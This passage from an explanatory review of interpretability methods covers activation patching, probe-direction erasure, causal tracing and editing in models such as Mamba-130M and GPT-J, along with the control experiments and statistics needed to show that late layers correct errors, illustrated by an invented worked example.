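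The content of the inserted state hardly mattered either. In the main experiment, random vectors of the same length raised the margin by 0.920, compared with 0.953 for the states from matched sentences. In the fully trained model, both replacements lowered it by about 4.12. Without the random vectors, the gain in the early model would have looked like a repair by a better state. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that it comes from disrupting the state at the second "John".

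### Sufficient states and necessary directions

A state is sufficient if inserting it produces the answer, and necessary if the model cannot reach the answer without it. Jiang shows how much the two can differ in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that updates a running memory instead of using attention. Jiang fine-tuned it to track whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, and how deeply brackets are nested. Copying the whole state at layer 22, the second to last, recovered 97.5 percent of the gap between a clean and a corrupted run on the odd-or-even task and 98.4 percent on the bracket task. Yet deleting the direction that a probe used to read the answer lowered accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02 percent.

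The deletion did not remove the information the probe reads, so we can't conclude that the model doesn't use it. When Jiang trained new probes after such deletions, they were as accurate as the old ones in every case checked. For example, if a state consists of two numbers (y, y) and the probe reads the first, setting that number to zero leaves y in the second. Whether the model then fails depends on which of the two numbers it uses.

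Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no probe could beat guessing or 256 of the 768 dimensions were gone. On the odd-or-even task, this reduced accuracy above chance by 89 percent for Mamba-130M and 71 percent for Pythia-160M. Removing 256 random directions reduced it by only 1.3 and 2.4 percent, so the information did matter after all. However, the erasure was often incomplete, as probes fell to the level of guessing in only 4 of 16 runs on the pretrained models. On the bracket task, removing random directions alone reduced Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance by 41.8 percent.

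Getting the right answer after inserting a whole late state is weak evidence that later layers correct errors, because such a state is close to the output. If the model still recovers after one "error direction" is deleted, that is weak evidence against correction, because later layers may read the error from other directions.

The layer where a probe is most accurate is not always the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most damage. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30.2 points. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, and deletion did the most damage at layer 19.

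### Tracing a fact and editing it

An intervention can also succeed at a layer for reasons that have little to do with the item being studied. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, gets right. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in" and then restores clean MLP outputs a few layers at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Separately, they changed the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured how well the change worked.

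If facts are easiest to change at the layers where tracing locates them, tracing results should correlate with editing success. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

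Part of the reason is that editing worked at almost every layer. Success averaged 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7 percent must therefore reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. When they redesigned the edit to resemble tracing, tracing results became related to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

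So a successful edit at layer 6 is not evidence that the model stored the fact there, just as a successful repair doesn't show where an error arose. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Boman (2026) defines a system as sensitive to an intervention at some stage if the intervention changes the average error rate. A fall in errors shows that the intervention helps, but not that the stage is the only root cause, because every change at one stage also alters what happens in later ones.

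### Controls and what each one excludes

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Other layers of equal importance | Damage of this size spoils these answers wherever it occurs |
| Items with the same final margin that were never wrong midway | Weak final answers flip easily |
| Random vectors of equal length | Any disturbance of this size changes the answer |
| The same intervention on correct runs | The intervention spoils as much as it repairs |
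| Layers chosen on separate data | The best of many layers succeeded by luck |

A researcher can match two bands of layers for importance by measuring how much damage intervening on each one does on ordinary inputs, then adjusting the number of layers or the scaling factor until the damage is equal. The measure of damage has to suit the test. In Llama 3.1 70B, late layers matter for the current token and hardly at all for later ones, so a test of the answer's margin needs bands matched on the current token. Layers picked at random are a poorer comparison. *Readable, Faithful, Used* patched each of 32 layers and compared it with a randomly chosen one, and notes that the random layer can itself be important, which makes real effects look smaller. Gong and colleagues avoided this by matching their random sets of heads to the name movers in depth and in damage.

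*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares 33 "changed" cases with 33 matched controls that share their question and subject. It also warns against comparing recovery as a percentage, because the denominator, the gap between the two runs, differs between cases and can change sign. Raising a margin by 1 counts as 50 percent recovery if the gap was 2, and as 200 percent if it was 0.5. Comparing the raw changes in margin avoids this problem.

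Random vectors show how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone, as in the early Pythia model or in the arithmetic repairs, where 20.7 percent of the selected successes survived replacement by a random direction. But a random vector of equal length may not cause an equal disturbance, because the model's states may hardly vary along its direction. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions along which the states varied about as much as along the probe's. These deletions did almost no damage, so the damage from deleting the probe's direction was specific to that direction. Another control is to insert real states from other items. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), states from the same item restored more than any of 50 random reassignments of states to items, in every model tested.

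Testing a patch on correct runs matters most when they outnumber the failures. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a patch repairs 30 percent of the wrong answers but spoils 20 percent of the right ones. The model gains 12 correct answers and loses 12, so its accuracy stays at 60 percent.

Choosing layers on separate data guards against counting a lucky result from many attempts as a success. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* picked the best layer and position on one set of items and tested that choice on the rest, repeating the split 200 times. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* separates the data only partly in one analysis, which picks candidate layers on other cases but still takes the best layer and position within each case. A stricter test fixes the layers and positions before looking at the changed cases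 under evaluation.

If there is too little data to split, a permutation test can account for choosing the best layer out of many. *Readable, Faithful, Used* randomly reversed the signs of the measured effects, using the same reversals for all 32 layers, and recorded the largest layer effect each time. The effect at the real best layer has to exceed most of these maxima. The 240 items came from only 12 pairs, so the study reversed all the items in a pair together, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Treating the items as independent would have overstated the evidence.

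Akarlar's highest repair rate has a p-value of 0.025 when compared with unpatched runs. Multiplying it by 28, to correct for choosing among 28 layers, gives 0.7. This correction is too strict because neighbouring layers give similar results.

### A worked comparison

In the invented experiment described earlier, weakening the late layers changed the model's answers from right to wrong on 29 percent of the corrected items. The researcher now adds a second group of items that have the same final margins but that the model never got wrong midway. The researcher also weakens a band of middle layers, by an amount chosen to do as much harm on ordinary text as weakening the late layers does, and counts how many answers change from right to wrong.

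| Layers weakened | Corrected items flipped | Matched items flipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 29% | 12% | 17 points |
| Middle, equally important | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

The late layers flip 12 percent of the items that had no error to correct, so at most 17 of the 29 points have to do with the midway error. But damage to the middle layers also flips more corrected items than matched ones, by 6 points, which suggests that corrected items are somewhat more fragile in general. The effect specific to the late layers is

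(29 − 12) − (20 − 14) = 17 − 6 = 11 points

An experiment that reported only the 29 percent would have overstated the effect by a factor of more than two and a half.

Even 11 points would be hard to establish with the usual sample sizes. If the four rates are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 22 points with 200 items in each group, and from about −5 to 27 with about 93, the size of Deng's thirds. Testing the same items under both kinds of damage usually narrows the interval, as does measuring the change in margin instead of counting flips, because a count leaves out changes that don't cross zero.

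In Deng's models, the last change of sign often came near the middle of the network, so a middle comparison band could contain the layers that reverse the error. Damaging those layers would flip corrected items by disabling the correction being tested, and the subtraction would then remove part of the real effect. Researchers should first locate the reversal on separate items, then choose comparison layers outside it.

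### What a specific effect would still leave open

An effect of 11 points would show that the corrected items depend on the late layers more than generic importance and fragility can explain. It would not show that these layers detect errors, because outvoting predicts the same result. For example, suppose a corrected item and its matched item both end with a margin of +2. The corrected item has a margin of −1 midway and gains +3 from the late layers, while the matched item has +1 midway and gains +1. Removing the late contributions leaves the margins at −1 and +1, so only the corrected answer flips. This would happen even if the late layers added the same +3 to the corrected item regardless of whether the middle layers had made a mistake.

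To show that late layers correct errors, a researcher would need to find a pathway that detects the error and changes its output in response. In a push test, the late layers would have to respond more to a push towards the wrong answer than to an equal push towards the right one. Otherwise, they could just be cancelling any push, whatever its direction. The researcher would then have to find the components that carry the error signal. Blocking those components should stop the late layers' extra contribution without affecting the rest of the computation. Copying their signal into a run without an error should make the late layers push against a correct answer.

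Dahiya and Blondin show how to do one step of this. They used separate sentences to identify the heads that wrote the repeated name in the early model, then changed only the information these heads read at the first "John". The heads' output shifted towards the substituted name, so it depended on what they read there.

Dahiya and Blondin's fully trained model also has a head that looks like a corrector. It places 93 percent of its attention on the second "John" and lowers that name's score, and replacing its output with an average reduces the margin by 2.66. When they gave the early model this head's trained weights, the margin rose from −0.753 to +0.849. In the unaltered early model, other heads already favoured the wrong name, but this head gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention, so the error alone did not activate it. Even after training, the head may respond only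 to "John" occurring twice in the prompt. Silencing the heads that favour "John" in the trained model would help to decide this. If the suppressing head still lowered the name's score by as much, it would be responding to the repetition and not to an error in the earlier layers.
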